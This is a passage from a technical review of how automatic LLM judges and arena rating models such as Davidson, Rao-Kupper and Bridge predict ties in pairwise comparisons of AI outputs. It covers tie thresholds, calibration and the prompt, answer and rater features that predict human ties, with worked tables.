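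A two-step method recovered the lost differences. The judge first reduced both answers to fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts and missing support, and removed the citation style. It then compared these records. All five judges tested this way, including two open models, picked the better answer on at least 96.5% of the moderate pairs. The method costs more than five times as much as a single comparison, and its first step may already do much of the judging when it records what support is missing. Still, the results show that a judge can ignore citations without calling more ties on unequal answers.

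### From no ties to 94%

The wording of a prompt can change how often a judge calls a tie, even when every version allows ties. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries to judge. In most of their experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, written by the same language model. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

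With the first prompt, the five judges had to choose which summary was better overall. They could answer "Tie", but none ever did. With the second, they had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, and they called ties on 71 to 84% of the same pairs. With the third, they had to write notes on each criterion with quotations as evidence, give scores from 0 to 5 using only those notes, and add up the scores. The tie rate rose to between 82% and 94%.

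The third prompt comes close to the human tie rate, but this doesn't show that the judges recognised equal quality. Nearly all the pairs were ties, so a judge that always answered "Tie" would have matched the annotators better. The method also relies on coarse scores, which could produce ties between summaries of unequal quality.

Tapwal and colleagues' test with source labels gives better evidence. They labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarization method, without changing the texts. Under the second prompt, tie rates fell from 71–84% to 8–22%, mostly because the judges chose the summary with the language-model label. Those ties were fragile, since an irrelevant label turned most of them into wins. Under the third prompt, tie rates hardly changed.

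### Matching the human tie rate

A developer can often bring a judge's tie rate close to the human one by changing only the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into ties. The table shows this for GPT-5-mini's verdicts on Zarei and colleagues' 1,200 pairs, with the article placed before the summaries. The last three rows use the same verdicts and are calculated from the published rates.

| What counts as a tie | Tie rate |
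|---|---|
| No "Equal" option: the winner changes with the order | 27.1% |
| "Equal" option: the judge answers "Equal" in both orders | 12.6% |
| "Equal" option: the judge answers "Equal" in at least one order | 39.0% |
| "Equal" option: anything except the same winner in both orders | 51.8% |

The same judge answered "Equal" in both orders in 66.9% of comparisons when it first wrote notes on the summaries and then compared them on one criterion at a time. If people called ties on 40% of these pairs, the third rule would give almost exactly the same tie rate. But as with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, similar tie rates don't show that the judge and people tied the same pairs, so the judge's tie recall could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%.

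A tie threshold chosen from labelled data can also match the human rate, with the same limitation. *ReFigBench* raised the largest score difference that counted as a tie from 0 to 2 and then to 5 points. This could only add ties, but three-way accuracy barely changed, going from 51.2% to 52.6% and then to 50.9%, because the extra ties corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

Small score differences can still help predict human ties. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in language models, had two annotators compare 350 pairs of outputs. Among the pairs on which they agreed, 66.7% were ties when an automatic judge's scores differed by at most half a point, compared with 34.1% when the scores differed by two points or more.

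## What features of a comparison predict a tie?

*Autoregressive Mosaics* finds that a small difference between a judge's scores for two answers weakly predicts a tie. Researchers have also studied the prompt, how evenly matched the two models are, and how much the two answers have in common.

### Easy prompts

Two models asked for the capital of France will probably both say Paris. Tang and colleagues suspected that many Arena draws come from prompts like this and provide little information about the models. They sampled 3,000 of their 106,000 text comparisons and had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity.

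Ties were 37% more likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 (a risk ratio of 1.37) and 35% more likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0, the most objective ones. If other prompts end in a tie 35% of the time, a ratio of 1.37 raises that to 48%. This modest difference could change a judge's verdicts, because at 48% a tie is the most likely label even when the decisive labels split 90 to 10.

The effect appeared only at the extremes. Prompts with a subjectivity rating of 5 produced fewer draws than average, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing. No other rating made a significant difference, though the sample may have been too small to detect one. With 500 votes per rating, each draw rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

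The draws probably include "both are bad" votes, because plain ties are usually rarer than the 30 to 40% in these datasets. The sample shows no clear sign that very hard prompts also produce more draws, though one might expect this if "both are bad" votes are included, since both models can fail on such prompts.

Nobody checked GPT-4.1's ratings of easiness and objectivity against human ratings. The two properties also overlap. For example, the question about France is both easy and objective, and the analysis doesn't show which property matters. Both may matter only because they make the two answers similar, and the ratings don't measure similarity.

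### Closely matched models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether draws are more common between models with similar ratings, this time using all 106,000 votes. They found almost no relationship. The risk ratio stayed close to 1 for nine-tenths of the comparisons and fell to between 0.89 and 0.96 only for the tenth with the largest rating gaps.

Their experiment with rating systems supports this. Elo, Glicko-2, an online version of Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill each predicted every vote from the models' current ratings, then updated them. The systems predicted a draw when the two models were rated closely enough, using a margin tuned on the first 5% of the votes. Elo did worse than the other three, which were right on 46 to 48% of votes in the search dataset and about 47% in the image dataset. If a third of the votes were draws, those three would have scored about 43% on search and 46% on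 images without ever predicting a draw, so predicting draws for closely rated pairs gained little accuracy.

Ratings computed without draws also predicted draws better than ratings computed with them, at every margin Tang and colleagues tried. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

Lee's analysis of Arena votes seems to contradict all this. Among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common when the two models were closer, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and winning margin. As noted earlier, the median tie rate was 11.4% for all these pairs and 21.1% for those whose decisive votes split no more unevenly than 60 to 40. Lee calculated the margins from decisive votes only, so ties couldn't shrink them directly.

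The sample is small, however. Lee's main analysis has 34 such pairs, and only 6 of them are close. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.77 to −0.29.

### Can both results be right?

Part of the contrast comes from comparing single votes with averages. Lee's tie rates have a median of 11.4% and a 90th percentile of 22.9%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 9 percentage points between pairs. Differences between pairs would then account for only about 7% of the variance in single votes, with the rest coming from variation between votes on the same pair. A correlation of −0.575 between averages means that the margin explains a third of that 7%, so the correlation between the margin and whether a single vote is a tie would be about −0.15.

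This can't be the whole explanation, because each of Tang and colleagues' risk ratios is also an average over many votes. A more likely reason is that their models were much more evenly matched. The higher-rated model won only about 62% of decisive votes in their text dataset, whereas the typical pair in Lee's main analysis split 82 to 18.

The Davidson model shows how much this matters. The table assumes that perfectly matched models tie 35% of the time.

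| Split of decisive votes | Predicted tie rate |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 35% |
| 62 to 38 | 34% |
| 74 to 26 | 32% |
| 82 to 18 | 29% |
| 95 to 5 | 19% |

Ties become much rarer only when one model is far better than the other. The nearly flat risk ratios are about what the Davidson model predicts for models this closely matched. Even the drop in the top tenth fits, if one model in those pairs wins between 67% and 77% of the decisive votes.

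Lee's pairs cover a wider range, and their tie rates fall faster than the standard models predict. If an even pair ties 21.1% of the time, the Davidson model predicts a tie rate of 17% at a split of 82 to 18, and the Rao-Kupper model predicts 15%. The actual median was 11.4%, but with only six close pairs, this gap could be due to chance.

Both results can hold because a large difference in ability makes ties less likely, but the differences between leading chatbots are often too small for their ratings to help predict ties. These small differences also weaken Tang and colleagues' argument that ties depend mostly on the prompt, because their data could hardly have shown a strong effect of rating closeness.

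Two unrelated models can win equally often with very different styles, so similar ratings don't imply similar answers. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of one model tie more often than unrelated models, which suggests that ties depend on resemblance as well as ability.

### A tie term for each pair of models

One way to allow for this is to give each pair of models its own tendency to tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* does so with a "factored" tie model, which replaces Rao-Kupper's single threshold $\eta$ with a separate one for models $i$ and $j$:

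$$\eta_{ij} = \sum_{f=1}^{k} \left( a_{if}\,c_{jf} + a_{jf}\,c_{if} \right).$$

Each model $i$ has two lists of $k$ numbers, where $k$ is the number of factors. The values $a_{if}$ are fitted to the votes, and the values $c_{if}$ are fixed in advance.

Fitting a separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs in the data would risk overfitting. A model with 10 factors instead uses 1,290 numbers to describe ties among 129 chatbots. The fixed lists come from cosine waves, not from the chatbots' characteristics, so the factors can show which pairs tie often but not why.

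*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fitted these models to 1.37 million Arena votes. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, with more weight on pairs with more votes. The held-out column shows the error on 10% of the data after fitting to the other 90%.

| Rao-Kupper version | Error, all data | Error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
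| 10 factors | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 factors | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Using 20 factors cuts the error by 84% on the data used for fitting but barely reduces it on held-out data. Using 10 factors halves the held-out error. The size of the held-out errors suggests that the test left out whole pairs of models, because a random tenth of the votes would contain far fewer ties to miscount. If so, the 10-factor model can use two chatbots' results against other chatbots to partly predict how often the two will tie.

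The paper's headline result is an even larger improvement. It reports that factored ties reduce errors by two orders of magnitude, apparently for each chatbot's overall tie rate against all opponents. That is also a total, and none of these tests measures how well the model predicts which individual votes were ties. The model can't distinguish ties from other votes within a pair, because it gives every vote between the same two chatbots the same tie probability.

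The log loss shows that the better totals help little in predicting single votes. Predicting the overall tie rate for every vote would give the actual ties a probability of 20.4%. The published losses imply that the basic Rao-Kupper model gave them a geometric average of 20.6%, and the 20-factor version 20.9%. These figures are for the data used in fitting, so they probably overstate how well the models would predict new votes.

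Such a small gain can accompany a large drop in the error on totals. Suppose two chatbots met 5,000 times and tied 1,100 times, while the basic model predicted 1,000 ties. A better model would remove this error of 100 ties, but it would raise the predicted tie probability for each vote only from 20% to 22%.

### A tie term for each prompt

Frick and colleagues let the tie tendency depend on the prompt instead. Their system takes a prompt $z$ and outputs a score for every chatbot plus one tie coefficient. One version uses the Rao-Kupper formulas with a prompt-dependent threshold $\eta(z)$. A question with one short correct answer could get a high threshold and a request for a poem a low one, which would capture the pattern Tang and colleagues found.

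A second version, the "grounded" Rao-Kupper model, adds the "both are bad" button. It imagines a third, bad chatbot with a fixed score of zero. If $\beta_A(z)$ is chatbot A's score on the prompt, $\varphi_A = e^{\beta_A(z)}$ is its strength and $\lambda(z) \geq 1$ is the tie coefficient, then

$$P(A) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \lambda\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{\varphi_B}{\varphi_B + \lambda\varphi_A + 1},$$

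$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B},$$

and a plain tie gets the remaining probability. With $\lambda = 1$, nothing remains and plain ties are impossible, but voters can still reject both answers.

The table shows what happens when two equally strong chatbots become better at a prompt while $\lambda$ stays at 2.

| Strength of each chatbot | Each wins | Plain tie | Both bad |
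|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 31% | 27% | 11% |
| 20 | 33% | 32% | 2% |

The score difference is zero in every row, yet plain ties rise while the other kind falls. A model that merges the two kinds would capture only the fall in their total, from 60% to 34%. The basic Rao-Kupper model uses only the score difference, so it would predict the same tie rate for all three rows.

The grounded scores also provide some information about absolute quality. Frick and colleagues used them to estimate how often a chatbot's answers would meet a voter's minimum standard. OpenAI's o1 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini came out about equal on suspenseful horror stories but not on arithmetic.

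The published tests don't show whether the system predicts ties. Frick and colleagues report its overall loss on held-out votes and liken the equal-probability baseline to a coin flip, which suggests that this loss covered only the two possible winners. They then used grounded versions of the system to choose a chatbot for each prompt on the live Arena. The best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single chatbot it could choose. But choosing well only required predicting which chatbot was likely to do best. Frick and colleagues don't report tie recall or precision for either test, or compare a prompt's tie coefficient with how often people voted for a tie on that prompt.

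### The facts in each answer

The prompt and the model names can only indicate that a tie is likely, because whether two particular answers are equally good depends on what they contain. Identical answers are easy to predict as ties, but most pairs require a measure of how much the answers differ.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by the facts they cover. It used 5,103 single-question comparisons from Search Arena, where chatbots answer with the help of web search. For each comparison, GPT-4.1 read both answers and passages from the cited web pages, and listed the facts, called nuggets, that a good answer might include (about 12.5 on average). It then marked each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by each answer, and the answer that covered more nuggets won.

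The method calls a tie when the two coverage scores differ by no more than 0.07. With 12 or 13 nuggets, one fully supported fact moves a score by about 0.08, so a tie means the answers differ by less than one fact. When GPT-4.1 listed nuggets from the answers alone, it found fewer. This made the scores coarser, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1.

GPT-4.1 also compared the answers directly. The table shows how both methods did on the roughly 3,475 pairs where the voter picked a winner. The last two rows are derived from the published counts.

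| | Nuggets | GPT-4.1 directly |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the voter | 1,862 | 2,298 |
| Opposite winner | 817 | 1,102 |
| Tie | about 800 | about 75 |
| Correct when it named a winner | 70% | 68% |

The nugget method made 285 fewer reversals than GPT-4.1, mainly because it named fewer winners. If GPT-4.1 had named as few winners at its original accuracy, it would have made about 870 reversals, removing more than four-fifths of the gap. Counting facts therefore seems to pick winners about as well as direct comparison does, and to produce ties on many of the pairs where GPT-4.1 would have guessed.

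Fact coverage carries some information about which pairs tie, but not much. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues chose the threshold so that the method would split the human ties about equally among a win for the first answer, a tie and a win for the second. This fixes tie recall at about one third, the same as a uniform guess, however good the method is. Comparing this with the pairs that had a winner is more informative. The method called a tie on only 23% of those pairs, and its tie calls were about 1.3 times as likely to be right as random ones.

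GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of all pairs, although voters chose a tie on 20.5% and "both are bad" on another 11.4%. The counts imply that voters had chosen one of those two options on about 140 of the 217 pairs that GPT-4.1 called ties. Its precision was therefore about 65%, twice what random calls would achieve, but its recall was only about 9%.

The prompt may explain both figures. Its instructions to GPT-4.1 were to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Few pairs fit that description, and those that do are probably among the clearest ties. The instructions didn't cover two equally bad answers, or two different answers of equal value.

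Nugget scores can also miss what matters to the reader. One user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred an answer about cooking methods and varieties, although an answer about history and nutrition got the higher nugget score. Another user might have liked both equally. On ambiguous prompts like this one, the method and the user picked opposite winners in 19% of comparisons, compared with 15% on prompts that mainly required knowledge.

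### Features that a language model names

Researchers chose the fact coverage feature in advance. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) instead uses a language model to find the features. The model compares texts two at a time and writes a free-form description of how they differ and which text has more of each quality. A second step groups these descriptions into a shared list of features, such as "concrete illustrations" or "confrontational tone". A statistical model then estimates each text's score on each feature.

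If the language model doesn't mention a feature, the method takes this as a sign that the two texts are similar on it. In effect, each feature has its own kind of tie. Arnaudo and colleagues give every feature $k$ a number $\gamma_k$ for how readily the language model mentions it. With $\nu_k = e^{-\gamma_k}$, their formula for the probability that it doesn't mention the feature can be written as

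$$P(\text{no mention}) = \frac{\nu_k}{e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta} + \nu_k},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two texts' scores on that feature. This has the same form as the Davidson tie probability, with $\Delta$ in place of $d/2$.

The separate terms account for how often the language model tends to comment on each quality. Suppose it rarely comments on tone, with $\gamma_k = -1$, and often comments on evidence, with $\gamma_k = 1$. If two texts had equal scores on both, it would not mention tone 58% of the time and would not mention evidence 16% of the time. Not mentioning evidence is therefore a stronger sign of similarity than not mentioning tone.

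Applying this to AI answers could separate two kinds of tie that share a single label. If the language model lists no important differences, the answers are probably alike. If it lists several that favour different answers, as the annotators in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* often did, a tie may mean that the answers' strengths cancel out.

Nobody has yet tested the method for this purpose. Arnaudo and colleagues first used it on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted features. It recovered all 16, while a strong language model that read all the letters at once recovered 13. They then used the method to predict which of two Reddit replies had changed someone's mind. Predictions from the discovered features were correct for 62.6% of 800 pairs, compared with 59.3% for predictions from reply length alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every pair had a winner, so the test included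 no pairs that people had judged to be tied.

An extension of the method predicts an overall verdict by adding up the differences on all features, but the language model has to pick a winner. If the differences cancel out, each text gets a 50% chance, apart from any effect of their order. The extension therefore has the same limitation as the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the same prediction for a tie and for an even split.

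### How much do these features explain?

Where enough data has been published to estimate it, each feature explains only about 1 or 2% of the variance in whether a vote is a tie. If the easiest prompts tie 48% of the time and others 35%, difficulty explains at most 1.7%, even if half of all prompts are that easy. The nugget method's tie calls explain about 1%, and GPT-4.1's direct tie calls about 2%. These shares can't simply be added, because easy prompts also tend to produce answers with the same facts.

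The right comparison isn't 100%, though. Different people often label the same pair differently, and no feature of the pair can predict that. Let $t$ be the tie rate and $r$ the share of one person's ties that a second person also calls. The variance between pairs is $rt - t^2$, and the total variance of a tie label is $t(1-t)$. Features of the pair can therefore explain at most

$$\frac{rt - t^2}{t(1-t)} = \frac{r - t}{1 - t}.$$

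For Casu and colleagues' annotators, $t$ was about 23% and $r$ about 40%, which gives a ceiling of 22%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five people and 120 pairs, and Arena voters may differ. Still, it suggests that the known features capture only a small part of what could be predicted from the prompt and the answers, and that even a judge who used the text perfectly would leave most of the variation unexplained.

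Some of that remainder depends on who is rating. He and colleagues found that people who often called ties on one task tended to do so on another. If personal tie rates were spread evenly between 0% and 46%, they would explain about 10% of the variance, several times as much as prompt difficulty. A judge could estimate a person's tie rate from their earlier votes, but not from the prompt or the answers.

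## Can a tie threshold or recalibration repair a judge?

A developer who can't retrain a judge can still change how its scores become verdicts. The simplest change is to add a tie threshold, and a standard way to set one comes from machine translation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared automatic measures of translation quality with expert translators' error scores. The experts gave both translations the same score on 53% of English-German pairs, usually because neither contained an error. Two of the leading automatic measures output decimals and tied on about 1% of pairs, so they missed nearly every human tie.

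### Tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues' remedy, tie calibration, has four steps:

1. Score both answers in every labelled pair and take the difference.
2. Try each difference that occurs in the data as a tie threshold. Differences up to the threshold count as ties, and the higher score wins the other pairs.
3. Keep the threshold with the highest three-way accuracy.
4. Report tie precision and tie recall separately at that threshold.

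The table lists eight invented pairs, sorted by the size of the difference. A positive difference favours the first answer. The last column shows how many of the eight verdicts are correct if the threshold equals that row's difference.

| Pair | Score difference | Human label | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | Tie | 4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | Second better | 3 |
| 3 | +0.4 | Tie | 4 |
| 4 | −0.6 | Tie | 5 |
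| 5 | +0.9 | First better | 4 |
| 6 | −1.2 | Second better | 3 |
| 7 | +1.5 | Tie | 4 |
| 8 | −2.1 | First better | 4 |

Without a threshold, the judge gets three pairs right. The best threshold, 0.6, raises that to five. The judge then labels pairs 1 to 4 as ties, and three of those are human ties, so tie precision is 75%. It misses the human tie on pair 7, so tie recall is also 75%. The threshold also introduces an error on pair 2, where the judge had picked the right winner and now labels the pair a tie.

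On the English-German data, the best measure, Metric-X, reached 60.5% three-way accuracy with a threshold of 0.04. Without a threshold, it couldn't have exceeded about 47%, because it almost never predicted a tie.

Much of that gain takes no skill, however. Calling every pair a tie scores 53.4%, and tie calibration can always do this by setting a large enough threshold. Every measure therefore scores at least 53.4% on the data used to set its threshold, and the weakest one scored exactly that. Deutsch and colleagues also report that another measure, COMET-22, has a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for ties than for winners at almost every threshold. But calling every pair a tie gives an F1 score for ties of about 70% on these data, so a high score may mostly reflect how common ties are.

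A threshold also produces verdicts that don't fit into a ranking. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the second answer ties with both others, but the third beats the first.

### Why the gain can be small

In *ReFigBench*, GPT-5.4 scored slides out of 100, and people compared the slides in pairs. Only 30% of the human labels were ties, so calling every pair a tie was a poor strategy. Tie thresholds of up to 5 points barely changed three-way accuracy, which peaked at 52.6% with a threshold of 2 points.

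People agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person labelled. With so few pairs, this figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the judge at its best threshold may be nearly as good as a second person. *ReFigBench* instead compares the 59.1% with the judge's 72% accuracy on decisive labels and finds the judge ahead. That comparison favours the judge, because people could also disagree about whether a pair was a tie.

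Accuracy stayed nearly constant because the judge identified more ties but got more decisive pairs wrong. The published counts imply that raising the threshold from 0 to 5 points increased tie recall from at most 13% to at least 39%, while accuracy on decisive pairs fell from around 70% to at most 56%. At the 5-point threshold, about 36% of the judge's ties matched a human tie, compared with 30% if it had called ties at random, a lift of only 1.2.

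Replacing the judge's winner with a tie helps only if the pair is more likely to be a tie than to have that winner. When the scores differed by 2 to 5 points, the judge picked the right winner on 58% of decisive pairs, so ties would have to make up at least 37% of pairs in that range for the change to help. Near the best threshold, gains and losses are about equal by definition, so moving it slightly changes little.

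The scores are also noisy. When GPT-5.4 scored the same slide three times, the scores had a typical standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points. The difference between two slides' scores therefore has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points from run to run, which is enough to move a pair across a 2-point threshold.

Averaging three runs raised accuracy on decisive pairs from 72.4% to 75.1%, excluding the few pairs whose average difference was exactly zero. But when the average difference was below 2 points, the judge picked the right winner only 53% of the time. *ReFigBench* concludes that the slides in these pairs are equally good. However, the 53% comes only from pairs on which a person picked a winner, so it shows that the judge can't rank those slides and gives little evidence about whether people see them as equal.

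### Does a threshold carry over to new data?

Deutsch and colleagues chose tie thresholds for one measure, BLEURT-20, on translations from 2021 and tested them on translations from 2022, and vice versa. For English to German, the best thresholds for the two years differed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, neither year's threshold worked on the other year's data. Expert ratings were tied on 23% of the 2021 pairs and 41% of the 2022 pairs, and on the 2021 data there was almost never a reason to call a tie.

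Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the change in tie rate caused the failure, and the Rao-Kupper model supports this explanation. If the chance of a tie on an evenly matched pair falls from 43% to 33%, the best threshold falls from 0.53 to zero, even if the judge's scores don't change. Instructing raters to use ties sparingly, changing the mix of models, or dropping "both are bad" votes could each have this effect.

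Deutsch and colleagues defend setting each measure's tie threshold on the test data itself when comparing measures, since every measure gets the same help. But the resulting accuracy is an optimistic estimate of how a judge would do on new pairs. Developers can avoid this by tuning the threshold on separate data, as Tang and colleagues did with their draw margin.

Some reward models need several thresholds. *R²LR* (Huang, Luo et al., 2026) trains a reward model that scores edited images on four aspects: consistency with a reference picture, adherence to the instruction, preservation of the rest of the image, and visual quality. Each aspect $a$ has its own threshold $\epsilon_a$, and two edits tie on that aspect if their scores differ by at most $\epsilon_a$. Separate thresholds are useful because people may notice a small difference in one aspect but overlook one of the same size in another.

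The reward model averaged 59.4% three-way accuracy across the four aspects on 1,000 pairs, compared with 54.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best prompted model. The prompted models gave whole-number scores and had no tie threshold, so only equal scores counted as ties. Some of the reward model's lead may therefore come from its thresholds.

On visual quality, the reward model was far more accurate than Gemini on pairs where people picked a winner (69.4% against 42.7%), but slightly less accurate over all pairs (49.7% against 51.1%). Ties must account for the reversal, because the reward model either missed more of them or called too many. The published accuracies imply that people tied on at least 39% of the visual-quality pairs, so a judge that always called a tie would score at least 39%. Huang and colleagues don't publish the thresholds or how they set them, so it's hard to say whether the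 same values would work elsewhere.

### Bridge

A threshold gives a verdict but no probability. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method called Bridge that turns a judge's output into probabilities for human labels. It assumes that every pair has a hidden score $z$, which is low if people tend to prefer the first answer and high if they tend to prefer the second. Two cut-points, $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2$, divide the scale into three labels:

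$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(\alpha_1 - z), \qquad P(\text{second}) = 1 - \sigma(\alpha_2 - z),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\alpha_2 - z) - \sigma(\alpha_1 - z),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With cut-points at −0.8 and 0.8, a pair with $z = 0$ has a 31% chance of a win for the first answer, a 38% chance of a tie and a 31% chance of a win for the second. At $z = 1$ the chances are 14%, 31% and 55%. This is the Rao-Kupper model in another notation, so a tie can be the likeliest label only if the cut-points are more than 1.39 apart.

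Fitting Bridge takes three steps:

1. Obtain the judge's probabilities for the three labels, either directly from the model's output or by sampling its verdict 50 times.
2. Find one judge score $z_J$ for each pair, and one set of cut-points for the judge, that together reproduce those probabilities as closely as possible.
3. Use human labels to fit the human cut-points and the formula $z = (z_J - \gamma^\top x)/\beta$. Here $x$ lists features of the pair, such as the difference in length, $\gamma$ says how much each feature distorts the judge's score relative to people's, and $\beta$ adjusts the scale.

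Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 5,000 Arena comparisons and on BigGen Bench, where people rate single answers on a five-point scale. They fitted Bridge with 20 to 320 human labels and no features. Averaged over the judges, Bridge had better accuracy, log loss and calibration than the judges' raw probabilities. Its advantage over an ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities was clear mainly on BigGen Bench. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, putting up to 80 labelled examples in the judge's prompt helped only slightly.

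Adding features improved the predictions a little more, though most of the gain came without them. The fitted features also show that, on Arena, the judges gave less credit than people did for long or creative answers and more for bold text.

Maia Polo and colleagues don't report tie recall or precision. Their calibration measure covers ties, but a judge can be well calibrated without any skill at recognising them.

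The design also limits what Bridge can learn about ties. Suppose a judge gives one pair an 80% chance of a tie and each answer a 10% chance of winning, and gives another pair a 10% chance of a tie and each answer a 45% chance of winning. The judge favours neither answer in either pair, so Bridge gives both pairs a score near the middle and almost the same tie probability. The features can move a pair along the scale, but the cut-points stay fixed. Bridge therefore can't learn that easy prompts produce more ties, which Frick and colleagues' prompt-dependent threshold can learn in principle.

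### Using the full distribution of scores

A language model that scores an answer from 1 to 9 gives a probability to each score, and most evaluators keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The two answers tie because the most likely score for both is 7, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

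In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that a judge's average score was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better answer, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average scores favoured the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively.

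The average also makes tie calibration more flexible. If a judge's scores are whole numbers, the threshold can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and moving it by one step may change the verdict on a large share of pairs. Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so a developer can adjust the threshold in much smaller steps.

If a developer uses the chance that the two scores match as the probability of a tie (36% in the example above), an unsure judge would give low probabilities even to the clearest ties. For example, a judge that spreads its probability evenly over five scores for each of two identical answers would give them the same score only 20% of the time. The developer would need to recalibrate the tie probabilities on human labels to correct this.

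Asking the judge to reason first removes much of the benefit of using its average score instead of its most likely one. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before scoring a RewardBench answer, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a narrower distribution, the average tends to be close to the most likely score.

Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other, the average is 65%. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, letting it choose either answer or a tie. It scored 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before taking a verdict.

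These tests show that many of a judge's ties hide a usable preference. They can't show whether the distribution helps to find real ties, because every RewardBench pair has a winner.

### Giving ties more weight

A developer with calibrated probabilities can also replace the rule of choosing the most probable label. One alternative is to divide each label's probability by its base rate (its share of all human labels) and choose the label with the highest result. If the probabilities are accurate, this rule maximizes average recall across the three labels. Each correct tie raises tie recall more when ties are rare, so the rule predicts rare ties at lower probabilities.

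Take 1,000 invented pairs and a judge whose probabilities are exactly right. It favours the first answer on half the pairs in each group.

| Group | Pairs | Favoured answer wins | Tie | Other answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Leaning | 400 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Close | 200 | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Overall, 18% of the labels are ties and each answer wins 41% of the time. The next table compares three rules that use the same probabilities.

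| Rule | Ties called | Tie recall | Tie precision | Accuracy on decisive pairs | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | 0 | 0% | none called | 76% | 62% |
| Divide by base rates | 200 | 33% | 30% | 66% | 60% |
| Triple the tie probability | 600 | 78% | 23% | 39% | 46% |

Dividing by base rates makes the judge predict a tie on every close pair. It then identifies 60 more ties but loses 80 correct winners, or 1.3 for each tie gained. Tripling the tie probability makes the judge predict ties on the leaning pairs too, which adds another 80 correct ties but loses another 220 correct winners, or 2.8 for each tie gained.

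Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose naming the wrong winner is twice as bad as confusing a tie with a win. On a close pair, naming the favoured answer has an expected loss of 0.30 + 2 × 0.30, or 0.90, while calling a tie has an expected loss of 0.70, so a tie is the better verdict even though it isn't the most likely label. On a leaning pair, the expected loss is 0.70 for naming the favoured answer and 0.80 for calling a tie, so the judge should still pick a winner.

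A developer who is filtering data for direct preference optimization may want this exchange, because a false winner teaches the chat model a preference that people don't have, while a false tie may only remove one useful example from a large dataset. The exchange makes less sense when the goal is to pick the most winners correctly. It is unnecessary for estimating the tie rate, because the judge's tie probabilities already add up to the correct total of 180.

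Dividing by base rates can give very poor predictions when ties are very rare. If ties make up 5% of labels and each answer wins 47.5% of the time, the rule multiplies the probability of a tie by 9.5 relative to the probability of a win. For a pair with an 8% chance of a tie and a 70% chance that one answer wins, it would predict a tie and be wrong 92% of the time. Deutsch and colleagues suggest a more direct approach: choosing the tie threshold that gives the balance of precision and recall a particular use requires.

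### What a threshold can't add

Moving a tie threshold changes how many pairs the judge calls ties, but not their order. In the eight-pair example, the judge can call a tie on pair 7 only if it also calls ties on pairs 5 and 6, where people preferred one answer, so no threshold can identify all four ties without making those two mistakes.

In the extreme case, score differences have nothing to do with which pairs people call ties. Suppose also that the judge picks the right winner on a share $a$ of decisive pairs, however large the difference is. If the human tie rate is $t$ and the judge calls ties on a share $q$ of pairs, its three-way accuracy is

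$$qt + (1-q)(1-t)a.$$

This is linear in $q$, so the best choice is to call a tie either never or always. Tie calibration would pick the better of the two and report its accuracy, but the judge would still be unable to recognise a tie.

The other methods can do more only where they use more information. The full distribution of scores keeps detail that a single whole number loses, and Bridge's features can help correct for things the judge weighed badly, such as length. When a judge confidently gives very different scores to two answers that people consider equal, neither is likely to help much, and the judge needs to produce better scores.

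## Does training on tie labels help?

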